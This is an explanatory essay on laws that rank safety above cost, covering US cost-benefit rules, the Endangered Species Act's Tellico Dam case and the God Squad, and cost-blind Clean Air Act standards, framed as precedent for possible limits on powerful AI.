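# Laws that put safety ahead of cost, and whether they can justify limits on powerful AI

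## What it means for a law to put safety ahead of cost

Before a safety regulator orders factories to fit a filter or carmakers to add an airbag, it usually estimates how much harm the rule would prevent and what it would cost, and looks for a rule whose benefits are worth the expense. A smaller number of statutes instead direct the regulator to secure a level of safety first and leave cost out of that decision, and a few ban an activity outright. Examples include laws on wildlife protection, air quality, food additives, workplace chemicals, nuclear power and arms control.

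Legislators now face the same choice over powerful AI. Some bills would forbid the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most fields, though definitions vary by bill. Others place duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them. Much of the argument on both sides concerns catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale. Statutes and bills set their own thresholds for that harm in deaths or dollars. Whether older safety statutes offer a precedent for banning such systems depends on how those statutes treat cost, which is easiest to understand by comparing them with the ordinary practice they depart from.

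### How US agencies weigh costs and benefits

Cost-benefit balancing means choosing a rule by comparing the value of the harm it prevents with what it costs. In the US federal government, the practice comes mainly from presidential orders. Ronald Reagan's 1981 order directed agencies to regulate only where the economic benefits outweighed the costs, and Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 replaced it but kept its substance, according to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* says Executive Order 12866 is still the main source of the duty to weigh costs and benefits for most agencies. The order (text from GovInfo) directs agencies to assess the costs and benefits of the available alternatives, including not regulating, and to consider effects that are hard to measure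 as well as those that can be quantified. Agencies should then choose the approach that maximises net benefits, "unless a statute requires another regulatory approach".

Before publishing rules, agencies send drafts to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains that a 2025 amendment extended this requirement to the historically independent regulatory agencies. The reviews are ongoing, and OMB's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* lists a proposed Homeland Security fee rule that arrived on 20 August 2026.

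White House guidance known as Circular A-4 describes what a good analysis should contain. The version in force dates from September 2003. The Biden administration issued a replacement of more than 90 pages in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the replacement applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025. Executive Order 14192 of 31 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed OMB to revoke the new circular and reinstate the old one, which it did in February. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still favours an update, with caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

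For each new regulation, Executive Order 14192 requires an agency to identify at least ten old ones for repeal. It also required the total added cost of new rules in fiscal year 2025 to be "significantly less than zero". Under the order's text, deaths or illnesses that a rule prevents do not count toward either requirement. The order therefore caps cost without weighing it against benefits, much as some safety statutes cap risk regardless of cost.

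Weighing costs against benefits leaves room for judgment. A rule that the Department of Transportation issued in April 2026 requires its agencies to explain why a regulation's benefits outweigh its costs, or why the regulation is warranted even if they don't, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). Agencies may also skip the analysis if they give a reasoned finding that the safety need makes it unwarranted. Some critics want to exempt whole fields, such as tax and transfer rules, from the analysis that OIRA requires. In *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Speck (2026) reports the argument of Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that this analysis gives no useful guidance there.

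### The value of a statistical life

An agency needs a dollar value for preventing a death before it can compare deaths prevented with costs. It uses the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying and does not estimate what any particular person is worth. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to eliminate a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life for that group is $14.2 million.

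That is the U.S. Department of Transportation's current official figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists values that rise steadily from $9.1 million in 2012, as the department adjusts for prices and real incomes. The method dates back to Trottenberg and Rivkin's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013). Other agencies may use other numbers. The 2003 Circular A-4 mentions studies with values from $1 million to $10 million and recommends none of them, though it advises against varying the value by age, as the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* notes.

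Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, and an upgrade costing $50 million a year would cut that chance to 1 in 1,000,000. Expected deaths would fall from 0.1 to 0.001 a year. At the official value of $14.2 million a life, the 0.099 lives saved each year are worth about $1.4 million. A regulator who weighs costs against benefits would reject the upgrade, because it costs about $505 million for each life saved. For the benefits to match the cost, the official value of a life would have to be more than 35 times higher, or the accident would have to kill about 35,600 people.

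This arithmetic measures risk only as probability multiplied by deaths. A plant that kills one worker every ten years has the same expected death toll as this one, although it could never wipe out a town. Executive Order 12866 lets a regulator consider benefits that can't be quantified, so a regulator could argue that losing a town is worse than the number of deaths suggests, but would have to show that this outweighs a gap of more than $48 million a year. The result also depends on the figure of 1 in 10,000, and rare accidents seldom provide enough cases to measure such a probability.

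### Why a statute overrides the analysis

An executive order is an instruction from the president to subordinates, so it cannot release an agency from a duty that Congress imposed. The orders on regulatory costs include this limit. Executive Order 13563 (Federal Register, 2011) requires a reasoned determination that a rule's benefits justify its costs, but only "to the extent permitted by law". The 2025 order that set the ten-for-one rule applies it "unless prohibited by law" and creates no right that anyone can enforce against an agency in court. A company that wants a judge to strike down an expensive rule therefore needs an argument based on a statute.

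In early 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in a rule on combustion turbines that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing air pollution while it looked for better techniques. Critics accused it of pricing human life at zero. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) replied that the agency's legal duties had not changed, because the Clean Air Act directs EPA to regulate without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits. That claim is too broad, since parts of the Act do make cost a factor, but an agency may calculate costs and benefits for the White House and still have no authority to let the result decide the standard. It is harder to say what an agency may do when its statute doesn't mention cost, a question the courts addressed in clean air cases.

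### Lexical priority and its legal forms

Lexical priority means that a decision-maker must meet one goal first and can consider other goals only when choosing among the options that meet it. The name comes from the dictionary, where the second letter of a word affects its position only among words that share the first. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should reason this way about risk, but legislators have written versions of it into law, and each version leads to a different result for the plant.

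One version is the cost-blind standard, which the law requires the regulator to set without considering the cost of compliance. Suppose the regulator looks only at safety and sets a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. The plant runs at ten times that risk, so it must act, and the upgrade brings it well inside the limit. Nobody needs the $1.4 million figure to decide this. The operator can still consider cost when choosing how to comply. If a second design costs $15 million a year and brings the risk to 1 in 150,000, the operator may choose it, since both designs satisfy the limit. How demanding the standard is also depends on the limit chosen. If the limit were 1 in 5,000, the plant would already comply and nothing would change.

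A feasibility limit is a duty to reduce risk as far as technology and the industry's survival allow, even if the costs exceed the benefits. The regulator has to find out whether the $50 million upgrade works and whether the industry could pay for it and survive. If plants of this type each earn $300 million a year, they can afford the upgrade, so it becomes compulsory and the $15 million design is not enough. If they each earn only $30 million, the law requires only the cheaper design, which leaves the public with a risk of 1 in 150,000. A feasibility limit therefore puts safety ahead of cost only until the industry's survival is at stake. As a result, the same accident risk can require quite different precautions in a rich industry and a poor one.

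A categorical prohibition bans an activity or product as a class, with no case-by-case weighing, so the plant closes. The operator cannot keep it open by offering to install the upgrade or by proving that it is safer than other plants. The cost of safety changes from $50 million a year to the value of everything the plant produced, minus the value of whatever replaces it. The replacement may also be dangerous. If customers turn to a source that kills an average of 0.2 people a year, the ban has doubled the expected deaths. Legislators can consider all this before they vote, but once they enact the ban, the regulator has no authority to reopen the comparison for a single plant.

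Legislators can soften any of these rules with an exemption route, which lets a named body lift the priority in a particular case. Suppose a committee of senior officials can excuse a plant from the 1 in 100,000 limit if closing it would black out a region. The plant could then keep running at 1 in 10,000 without an upgrade. How much priority safety keeps depends on who sits on the committee, what they must find before they vote, and whether a court can review the decision. If the committee grants every request, the law is back to balancing safety against cost, whereas the rule stays close to absolute if the committee almost never meets. Even then, the rule's strength may not last once someone with enough influence is unable to get an exemption.

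### Triggers and residual risk

Every priority rule needs a trigger, meaning a level of risk or a fact that brings it into force. The trigger is a risk of 1 in 100,000 for the cost-blind limit and the plant's membership in the forbidden class for the ban.

With a numerical trigger, the outcome depends heavily on an estimate of the risk. If the operator's engineers put the existing risk at 1 in 200,000, the plant already complies and the operator need do nothing. If the regulator's engineers put it at 1 in 10,000, the operator must find a remedy whatever it costs. Under balancing, the same disagreement would change the upgrade's estimated benefit from about $57,000 a year to $1.4 million a year, but would not change the decision. Where nobody can estimate the risk with any confidence, the outcome depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. A factual trigger avoids the estimate, but it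 covers harmless members of the class too and invites arguments about where the class ends.

Meeting a law's safety requirement seldom removes all danger. The risk that remains, which the law tolerates, is called residual risk. For the upgraded plant, it is 1 in 1,000,000 a year. Even risks that look negligible at one plant add up across an industry. A hundred plants running for fifty years exactly at the legal limit of 1 in 100,000 a year would have about a 5 per cent chance of at least one accident that kills 1,000 people. If every plant had the upgrade, the chance would be about 0.5 per cent. A limit set for each plant separately is therefore a poor guide to how much danger a country has accepted, unless the law also controls the number of plants.

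Some statutes appear to tolerate no risk at all. Read literally, a law that allowed only plants with no chance of a fatal accident would close the upgraded plant over its one chance in a million. Regulators applying such a law sometimes claim a de minimis exception, an implied exception for risks too small to matter. Whoever decides which risks are too small is then setting a threshold that the legislature did not write, and cost may influence that decision without anyone mentioning it.

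### Questions to put to each law

A statute's wording only partly determines how much priority safety has in practice. That priority depends on what triggers the rule, who has to prove that the trigger has been met, and how cost still affects the decision. Cost may be considered openly, as a ceiling on what an industry must pay or as a way to choose among compliant designs, or less openly, when a regulator decides where to set the limit.

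It also matters who can lift the rule and on what grounds. A committee or a minister may have that power, or only the legislature. Finally, it matters what happened when the rule became expensive. Even if a statute forbids a regulator to consider cost, the legislators who passed it can still amend it, and they may reconsider lexical priority once the rule costs $50 million a year for 0.099 expected lives saved.

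## The Endangered Species Act and the Tellico Dam

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 put the survival of a species ahead of federal agencies' other goals, and within five years a dispute over a nearly finished dam tested that priority. Section 7 of the original Act required every federal agency to ensure that actions it "authorized, funded, or carried out" did not jeopardise the continued existence of an endangered species or destroy habitat that the Secretary of the Interior had found critical to it. The section did not mention cost, and nobody had the power to exempt an agency from it.

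### The dam and the fish

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. The reservoir would flood about 16,500 acres, much of it good farmland. TVA expected the project to bring development along the shore, flood control, recreation and enough extra electricity to heat 20,000 homes. In August 1973 David Etnier, a fish biologist at the University of Tennessee, discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would cover. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act four months later.

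Opponents of the dam petitioned the Secretary of the Interior to list the fish as endangered. He did so in the autumn of 1975 and then declared the part of the river where it lived critical habitat, after searches of more than 60 other watercourses had found no other snail darters. His findings triggered section 7, and TVA never challenged them in court.

TVA kept building, and when the opponents' lawsuit came to trial in April 1976, the project was about 80 per cent complete and had cost $78 million. The trial judge found that $53 million of that would be unrecoverable. He accepted that the reservoir would probably jeopardise the fish, but refused to stop the dam because he thought it unreasonable to apply a new statute to a project so far advanced. An appeals court reversed him, holding that judges are badly placed to decide how much money must go into a dam before it is worth more than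 a species. By 1978 spending had passed $100 million, and TVA had little left to do except shut the gates and finish some roads and bridges.

### Why the majority would not weigh the costs

In June 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* that the Act barred the agency from closing the dam's gates. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, began with the wording of section 7. He reasoned that closing the gates was a federal agency's action, that it would destroy the fish's habitat, and that the Act made no exception for projects already under way.

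Burger then looked at what Congress had left out of the Act. A 1966 statute had asked agencies to preserve habitat only as far as was practicable and consistent with their primary purposes. Bills introduced in 1973 contained similar qualifications, but the final Act dropped them. John Dingell, who managed the bill in the House, had given members the example of Air Force bombing practice that threatened whooping cranes on the Texas coast. Existing law gave the Secretary of Defense some discretion over whether to remove the threat, but the new law would require him to act. Burger concluded that Congress meant to halt and reverse the trend toward extinction "whatever the cost".

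TVA also pointed out that Congress had kept funding the dam every year, and that the appropriations committees had written in their reports that the Act did not apply to it. Burger answered that the spending laws themselves contained no such exemption. He reasoned that only a clear statement in a statute could repeal part of the Act, and that legislators voting on a budget are entitled to assume agencies will spend the money lawfully.

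The Court then had to decide the remedy. A judge who finds a violation of law does not have to issue an injunction, an order forbidding the conduct, and normally considers the hardship it would cause. Burger held that this discretion did not allow courts to let the dam go ahead. The Constitution gives Congress the job of ranking the nation's goals, and a court that withheld the injunction because the dam seemed more valuable would be replacing Congress's ranking with its own.

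He added a practical reason. A House committee had called the value of the genetic heritage in wild species "incalculable", since an unstudied plant might hold a cure for cancer, and a court could hardly weigh $100 million against that. But a value that nobody can calculate isn't necessarily larger than $100 million, and regulators often have to weigh benefits they can't quantify. The point about who decides supports the ruling better, because it doesn't depend on how much the fish was worth.

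### The dissents

Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, thought the majority had reached an absurd result that the text did not require. He read "actions" to mean those an agency is still deciding whether to take, while it has reasonable alternatives, and he thought Tellico was past that stage. He warned that on the majority's reading, a newly discovered water spider could shut down any federal installation in the country. Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who argued against the Tellico Dam, had conceded during the hearing that section 7 would apply even to the Grand Coulee Dam if an endangered species turned up there. Powell was certain that Congress would have debated consequences of that size if it had intended them.

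Burger replied that Powell's reading would make the words "carried out" redundant, because an agency's future actions all still need authorisation or funding. His argument about the text was stronger, though he admitted that nobody in Congress had discussed a nearly finished dam. The two men disagreed less about principle, since Powell accepted that the Court must enforce a clear command from Congress, however badly it serves the public interest.

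Justice William Rehnquist, in a dissent no other justice joined, would have let judges consider cost when deciding whether to issue an injunction. He doubted that the Act covered the dam, but argued that the trial judge could refuse an injunction even if it did, because the Act merely gave courts jurisdiction to enforce its provisions. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), the Court had held that judges kept their discretion even under a wartime price-control law that said an order "shall be granted" against violators.

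If Rehnquist had prevailed, section 7 would still have been absolute as written, but judges deciding whether to enforce it could have weighed the species against the project. Legislators who want to prevent this need to specify what a court must order as well as what an agency must do. The majority inferred the court's duty from the Act's strong language, and a different court might not.

### The Endangered Species Committee

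Powell predicted that Congress would soon amend the Act, and Congress did so less than five months later. The *Endangered Species Act Amendments of 1978* (U.S. Congress, 1978) kept the duty in section 7 but let a new Endangered Species Committee exempt projects from it. A federal agency, a state governor or an applicant for a federal permit can request an exemption. The Secretary of the Interior chairs the committee. The other permanent members are the Secretaries of Agriculture and the Army and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Council of Economic Advisers. The president also appoints a member from each affected state.

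An exemption needs five votes, cast in person. The committee must find that

- the project has no reasonable and prudent alternatives;
- its benefits clearly outweigh those of alternatives that would conserve the species, and it is in the public interest;
- it matters regionally or nationally.

The committee must also require measures to limit the damage, such as moving the animals, at the applicant's expense. The current text, in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation*, adds a condition that neither the agency nor the applicant has made irreversible commitments that closed off the alternatives after consultation over the species began. This would catch an agency that tried to build before getting an answer. The 1973 Act required agencies to ensure that their actions did not jeopardise a species, but a later amendment relaxed this trigger, and agencies must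 now ensure that an action "is not likely to" do so.

Congress had brought back cost-benefit balancing, but it gave the job to a committee of senior officials and used the word "clearly" in the test, which favors the species. The committee compares the project with its alternatives, so it doesn't have to put a price on the animal. It can still knowingly approve an extinction, which is why people call it the "God Squad".

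The amendments gave Tellico easier terms. The committee had to decide on Tellico and the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming within 90 days of the law's enactment. It could not refuse either dam an exemption for lacking regional or national importance, and if it missed the deadline, both would be exempt automatically.

On 23 January 1979 the committee unanimously exempted Grayrocks, with conditions, and refused Tellico, according to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979). It refused Tellico on economic grounds, finding that developing the valley around a free-flowing river was a reasonable alternative and that the reservoir's benefits did not clearly outweigh those of that plan. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser and a member of the committee, observed that the dam's benefits would not cover even the cost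 of finishing it.

TVA had already spent the $53 million that troubled the trial judge and Powell, and could not get it back by closing the gates. The committee therefore had to decide whether the reservoir's future benefits justified the remaining expense and the loss of the farmland and the river. Plater told Montana Public Radio that the committee's analysis was the most stringent economic study of a public works project in US history. He is hardly neutral, but the officials who sided with him had no stake in his lawsuit. Tellico is therefore a poor example of what is lost by putting species first, since the committee openly weighed costs against benefits and reached the same answer.

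### The rider

After the refusal, Senator Howard Baker and other Tennessee lawmakers won legislation exempting Tellico from the Act (EBSCO, *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter*). They passed the exemption as a rider, a provision attached to a bill on another subject, in the annual appropriations bill for energy and water projects. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill in September 1979, and TVA closed the dam's gates that November.

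Burger had refused to read a repeal into spending laws that never mentioned the Act. This time Congress wrote the exemption into the law itself, which left the courts nothing to enforce. The Supreme Court's ruling had protected the river for about fifteen months. A clear text could bind TVA and the judges but not a later Congress. It is also hard to see the rider as correcting a law that ignored costs, because Congress had already made that correction in 1978. The rider overrode the committee's economic judgment as well as the original rule.

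### What became of the snail darter

The reservoir destroyed the habitat at issue in the case, but the snail darter survived. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, including the Hiwassee, and later found populations that early searches had missed. The Fish and Wildlife Service reclassified the fish from endangered to threatened in 1984 and removed it from the list in 2022.

By then some scientists doubted that the snail darter was a species at all. Ghezelayagh and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon*, combined several lines of evidence and concluded that it is a population of the stargazing darter, a fish first described in 1886. "There is, technically, no snail darter," said Thomas Near of Yale, a senior author on the study, in Smithsonian magazine's *A tiny endangered fish delayed a dam's construction in the 1970s*.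 Near has also suggested that people called the fish a species because of what the label would do for conservation, a charge that Plater resents. The Center for Biological Diversity (2025), a conservation group, complained that politicians who want to weaken the Act had seized on the finding.

The finding might not have changed the case. Legal Planet's *What is a species* (2025) points out that the Act also protects subspecies and distinct populations, so the fish could have qualified as either, and that the study takes no position on whether it should have. Still, once the Secretary had listed the fish, TVA could not defend the dam by arguing about money, so anyone who wanted the dam had a strong reason to argue about the biology.

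### Exemptions since 1979

The committee has seldom met. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)* counted six applications up to January 2017. The committee had granted two, for Grayrocks and for timber sales in Oregon. Nearly all projects that raise a problem under section 7 go ahead after the agency changes the design, season or scale of the work. So for most agencies, the priority survived the 1978 amendments and mainly limits how they build.

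The amendments also contained a second route to an exemption, which nobody used for almost half a century. Under section 7(j), the committee must grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. The members vote, but they have no discretion over the result. The clause puts national security ahead of species without balancing the two, just as the 1973 Act put species ahead of dams. It reverses the order Dingell had described in his bombing range example.

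In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth invoked the clause for all oil and gas exploration and development in the Gulf of Mexico under the Interior Department's offshore programme. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf* that Hegseth argued environmental lawsuits made it impossible for companies to plan and the war with Iran had made domestic oil more important. A federal court declined to stop the committee from meeting, according to Mondaq's *Invoking The "God Squad" In A National Energy Emergency*. The committee unanimously granted the exemption on 31 March, about a week after Hegseth's request.

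The exemption was the third in the committee's history and covers much more than a single dam. The Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf, and about 50 remain. In 2020 federal biologists concluded that the offshore programme would jeopardise the whale unless operators changed their practices. A judge threw out that analysis in 2024, partly because it underestimated the risk of oil spills, and environmental groups sued again over its replacement in 2025. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision*, a federal court in Maryland dismissed the new suit as moot on 25 June 2026 because the exemption had left nothing to decide.

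Challenges to the exemption itself have so far failed on procedural grounds. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) reports that the federal district court in Washington dismissed three of them because, under the Act, appeals courts review the committee's decisions. That reading was open to dispute, since the review clause refers to exemptions granted under the ordinary test and does not mention the national security clause.

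In the one remaining case, oil and gas interests are asking the Fifth Circuit appeals court to decide whether the committee may attach conditions that protect wildlife to an exemption. The court has scheduled oral argument for 6 January 2027. The environmental groups have withdrawn their petitions there, and the court refused to let the Center for Biological Diversity join the case.

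## Clean air standards set without regard to cost

Section 109 of the Clean Air Act, which Congress enacted in 1970, requires EPA to set national limits on common air pollutants based on their health effects, without considering the cost of compliance. This requirement has lasted far longer than the snail darter's original protection, probably because states may consider cost when they decide how to meet the limits, and because the word "health" gives EPA considerable discretion in setting them.

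### National limits and state plans

EPA begins by listing a pollutant and publishing "criteria", a review of the scientific evidence about its effects. It then sets a primary standard, a maximum concentration in outdoor air that applies across the country. The Act requires a level that EPA's administrator judges "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". Six pollutants have such standards, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026). EPA must review each standard thoroughly every five years, with advice from an independent panel, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. The administrator may depart from the panel's advice but must explain why.

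The states then decide which polluters must cut their emissions, and by how much. A state can demand deep cuts from power stations and spare a struggling steelworks, as long as the air meets the limit. If an area exceeds the limit, EPA designates it a nonattainment area and the state must clean it up by a deadline. Under the Act's general rules, EPA can set that deadline up to ten years after the designation, depending on which controls are available and feasible, and can then grant two one-year extensions. Companies can also ask a state for a variance.

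Clean air standards are therefore based on health, but cost can affect the deadlines for meeting them. In 1981 Congress let EPA give steelmakers up to three more years to comply. This helped the industry without weakening the national limit, but people living near the mills had to wait longer for clean air.

### Why the courts kept cost out

Lead producers brought the first important challenge, after EPA limited lead in the air to 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 1978. They argued that EPA should have considered whether their industry could afford the limit or had the technology to meet it. In *Lead Industries Association v. EPA* (1980), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews national air standards, rejected this argument. It reasoned that Congress had expressly told EPA when to consider feasibility, and that an agency told to consider certain factors may not add others.

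Trucking companies and several states tried again to have cost considered after EPA tightened its standards for ozone and particulate matter in 1997. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that EPA may not consider cost when it sets a standard. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, thought the Clean Air Act's text was fairly clear. EPA must find the highest concentration of a pollutant that public health can tolerate, lower it to leave a margin of safety, and set the standard at that level.

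The challengers' best argument was that expensive rules can themselves damage health, for example by closing factories and impoverishing the people who depend on them. Scalia accepted this but answered that Congress had known it too, having ordered a study of compliance costs in 1967. The 1970 Act addressed the problem directly by letting EPA waive deadlines for plants whose continued operation was essential to public health. Other provisions told EPA to consider cost when it regulated new factories or decided when car emission limits should start. Scalia wrote that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". Since it had mentioned cost so often elsewhere, he would not find permission to consider it in words as modest as "requisite" and "adequate".

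The challengers also suspected EPA of secretly considering cost. Scalia replied in a footnote that proof of this would be grounds for throwing out the standard, but not for changing the law.

The constitutional argument was about the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving its lawmaking power to an agency. Under the Court's usual test, Congress may give an agency discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The D.C. Circuit had held in 1999 that EPA's reading of section 109 contained no such principle, because the agency could not explain how much pollution was too much.

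Scalia reversed that decision. He read "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary. He thought this gave EPA more guidance than many laws the Court had upheld, including several that told agencies to regulate in the "public interest". The Court had found only two statutes too vague, both in 1935, and had never required Congress to say exactly how much of a harm is too much.

### Breyer's case against zero risk

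Justice Stephen Breyer reached the same result for a different reason. He thought courts should normally read a statute's silence as letting regulators consider serious costs, since this helps them save more lives with the same resources. He made an exception for section 109 because of its legislative history. Senator Edmund Muskie, its main sponsor, had said that Congress should not limit itself to what seemed technologically or economically feasible, even if industries had to do what looked impossible.

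Breyer thought that setting standards without regard to cost could be rational. Opponents of the 1970 Act had warned that the 90 per cent cut in car emissions it required might destroy the car industry, but manufacturers then developed the catalytic converter. Cost estimates made before anyone has invented the technology are speculative, and arguments about them can take years. Congress could reasonably have decided to avoid that delay.

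Breyer also denied that a standard set without regard to cost would force EPA to shut down the economy. He reasoned that what counts as safe depends on the risks the public ordinarily tolerates. People call football equipment safe, for example, although it carries risks they would never accept in drinking water. Breyer would let EPA ignore risks that are trivial in context and would also let it count any harm to health that a rule itself causes. He observed that a standard requiring a return to the Stone Age would not protect public health, because preindustrial people were not very healthy.

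This gives EPA a reason not to set the standard at zero, but not a way to choose a level above zero. Breyer's appeal to the risks people ordinarily tolerate may also make cost a factor again, since people tolerate some risks mainly because avoiding them would be expensive.

### The stopping-point problem

If a pollutant does some harm at every concentration, a regulator who considers only health can always improve it by tightening the limit, until the limit reaches zero. Law professors Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz call this the stopping-point problem. Any reason to stop above zero has to be something other than health, and the law forbids EPA to consider the most obvious one, cost.

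The problem arises even if a pollutant has a safe level, as EPA's 1978 calculation for lead shows. EPA decided that children between one and five were the most sensitive group and that lead began to harm them above 30 micrograms per decilitre of blood. To keep 99.5 per cent of them below that level, it aimed for an average of 15. EPA attributed 12 of those 15 micrograms to other sources, such as paint flakes, which left 3 for lead in the air. Each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air added about 2 micrograms per decilitre of blood, so EPA set the limit at 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre.

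EPA made a choice at each step. Some studies put the contribution from other sources as high as 14.4, which would have produced a limit of 0.3, five times stricter. The agency also aimed to protect 99.5 per cent of children, and it estimated that 20,605 children in central urban areas would have more than 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood even if the air met the standard. Health alone cannot explain why it accepted that number rather than a lower one.

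EPA now treats all six pollutants as having no safe threshold. It has admitted that science does not settle exactly where to set a standard, and it calls the choice a "policy judgment". Scalia thought Congress could lawfully leave that judgment to an agency. Livermore and Revesz object less to the delegation than to the secrecy around the agency's reasons, because an agency that is not allowed to mention some of its reasons will have to give others instead.

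### How EPA arrived at 9 micrograms

Fine particles, also known as PM2.5 or soot, are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The record in the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) shows how two administrators applied the same words and reached different limits for these particles. In December 2020, EPA's administrator under Donald Trump kept the annual standard at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. The advisory committee was split, and he stressed the uncertainties in the research. He left the limit unchanged because it was already below 13.5, the average of the pollution levels reported in the main US studies based on air monitors.

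Joe Biden's EPA administrator reopened the question in 2021, and the agency reviewed newer studies. This time the whole committee agreed that 12 was too high. Most members recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and the others preferred 10 to 11. The administrator looked at the lowest average concentration in any of the key studies, 9.3, and in 2024 set the limit slightly below it, at 9. He also gave weight to studies that estimated pollution with computer models as well as monitors.

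Industry groups argued that the administrator's own evidence pointed to a limit of 10. EPA had acknowledged that a limit 15 to 18 per cent above a study's average, or about 10.7 to 11, would generally keep people's exposure below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. The administrator replied that he also wanted to protect people in the most polluted parts of each area, and the D.C. Circuit accepted this. The court added that the evidence could also support limits other than 9.

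New evidence explains part of the change from 12 to 9. But choosing between the average study and the lowest one is a judgment about how cautious to be, which section 109 leaves to the EPA administrator.

### The attempt to drop the new standard

EPA estimated that the 2024 soot standard would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion that year, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump EPA Bid to Abandon Biden Soot Pollution Rule*. EPA could publish the net-benefit estimate but could not rely on it in setting the standard. Industry groups and about half the states sued, arguing among other things that EPA should have considered cost and whether areas could meet the standard.

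EPA at first defended its decision to ignore both. In November 2025, under a new administrator, it asked the court to strike down its own rule. EPA could instead have tried to weaken the standard, but that would have required a new health-based justification, which could be challenged in court.

On 26 June 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused the request and upheld the standard. The states, quoting Breyer's concurrence, argued for considering cost when setting the level of the standard, and the court answered that *Whitman* ruled this out. The industry groups accepted that EPA may ignore cost at that stage, but they and the states argued that it should consider cost earlier, when deciding whether to revise a standard. Senior Judge Douglas Ginsburg rejected the distinction because considering cost earlier would have the same effect on the outcome. He applied the same reasoning to whether the standards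 could be met. Congress had known that some states might miss them and had dealt with that through enforcement.

The distinction matters because a president can protect industry by delaying a new standard. In 2011 Barack Obama told EPA to withdraw a stricter ozone standard it had drafted, citing the burden of regulation on a recovering economy. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed in August 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites that episode and asks the Supreme Court to decide whether EPA must consider cost and attainability before an early revision. The Chamber adds that much fine particle pollution now comes from sources that states struggle to control, such as wildfires and road dust. The Kentucky Attorney General filed a similar petition for the states. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reported no decision on either petition as of mid-November.

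Meanwhile, EPA must decide which areas exceed the limit, and a federal court in California has ordered it to finish by 6 February 2027. Jones reports that EPA began consulting states and tribes in October 2026 while saying it did not believe the standard should take effect. Some states may be able to exclude readings from a common type of monitor that appears to overstate pollution. People who cannot object to a rule's cost have good reason to examine the measurements that trigger it, just as they had good reason to examine the biology of the snail darter.

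### Bills to make attainability count

In July 2017 the House of Representatives passed the Ozone Standards Implementation Act, which would have amended section 109. If EPA found that a range of levels would protect health with an adequate margin of safety, the administrator could have considered "likely technological feasibility" as a secondary factor in choosing among them. The bill would also have given EPA ten years between reviews. The Senate never passed it. The Clean Air and Economic Advancement Reform Act, introduced in the House in 2025, is similar but makes attainability the secondary factor.

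These bills would still formally give health lexical priority. But when a pollutant has no safe level, people disagree about the range of acceptable options. For fine particles, the committee's members recommended limits from 8 to 11. If EPA had treated that whole range as protective, an administrator could have chosen 11 because it was more attainable, and this secondary factor would have decided almost everything in dispute.

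### Whether balancing would give cleaner air

Livermore and Revesz concluded that weighing costs against benefits would have produced a stricter limit than EPA's latest standard for each of five pollutants: lead, nitrogen oxides, sulphur dioxide, particulate matter and ozone. Environmental groups and industry have both tended to assume that counting costs would weaken air standards. Livermore and Revesz used the cost-benefit analyses that EPA prepares for the White House, publishing their findings in 2014 and updating them in 2016. They left out carbon monoxide because EPA had done no such analysis in its latest review.

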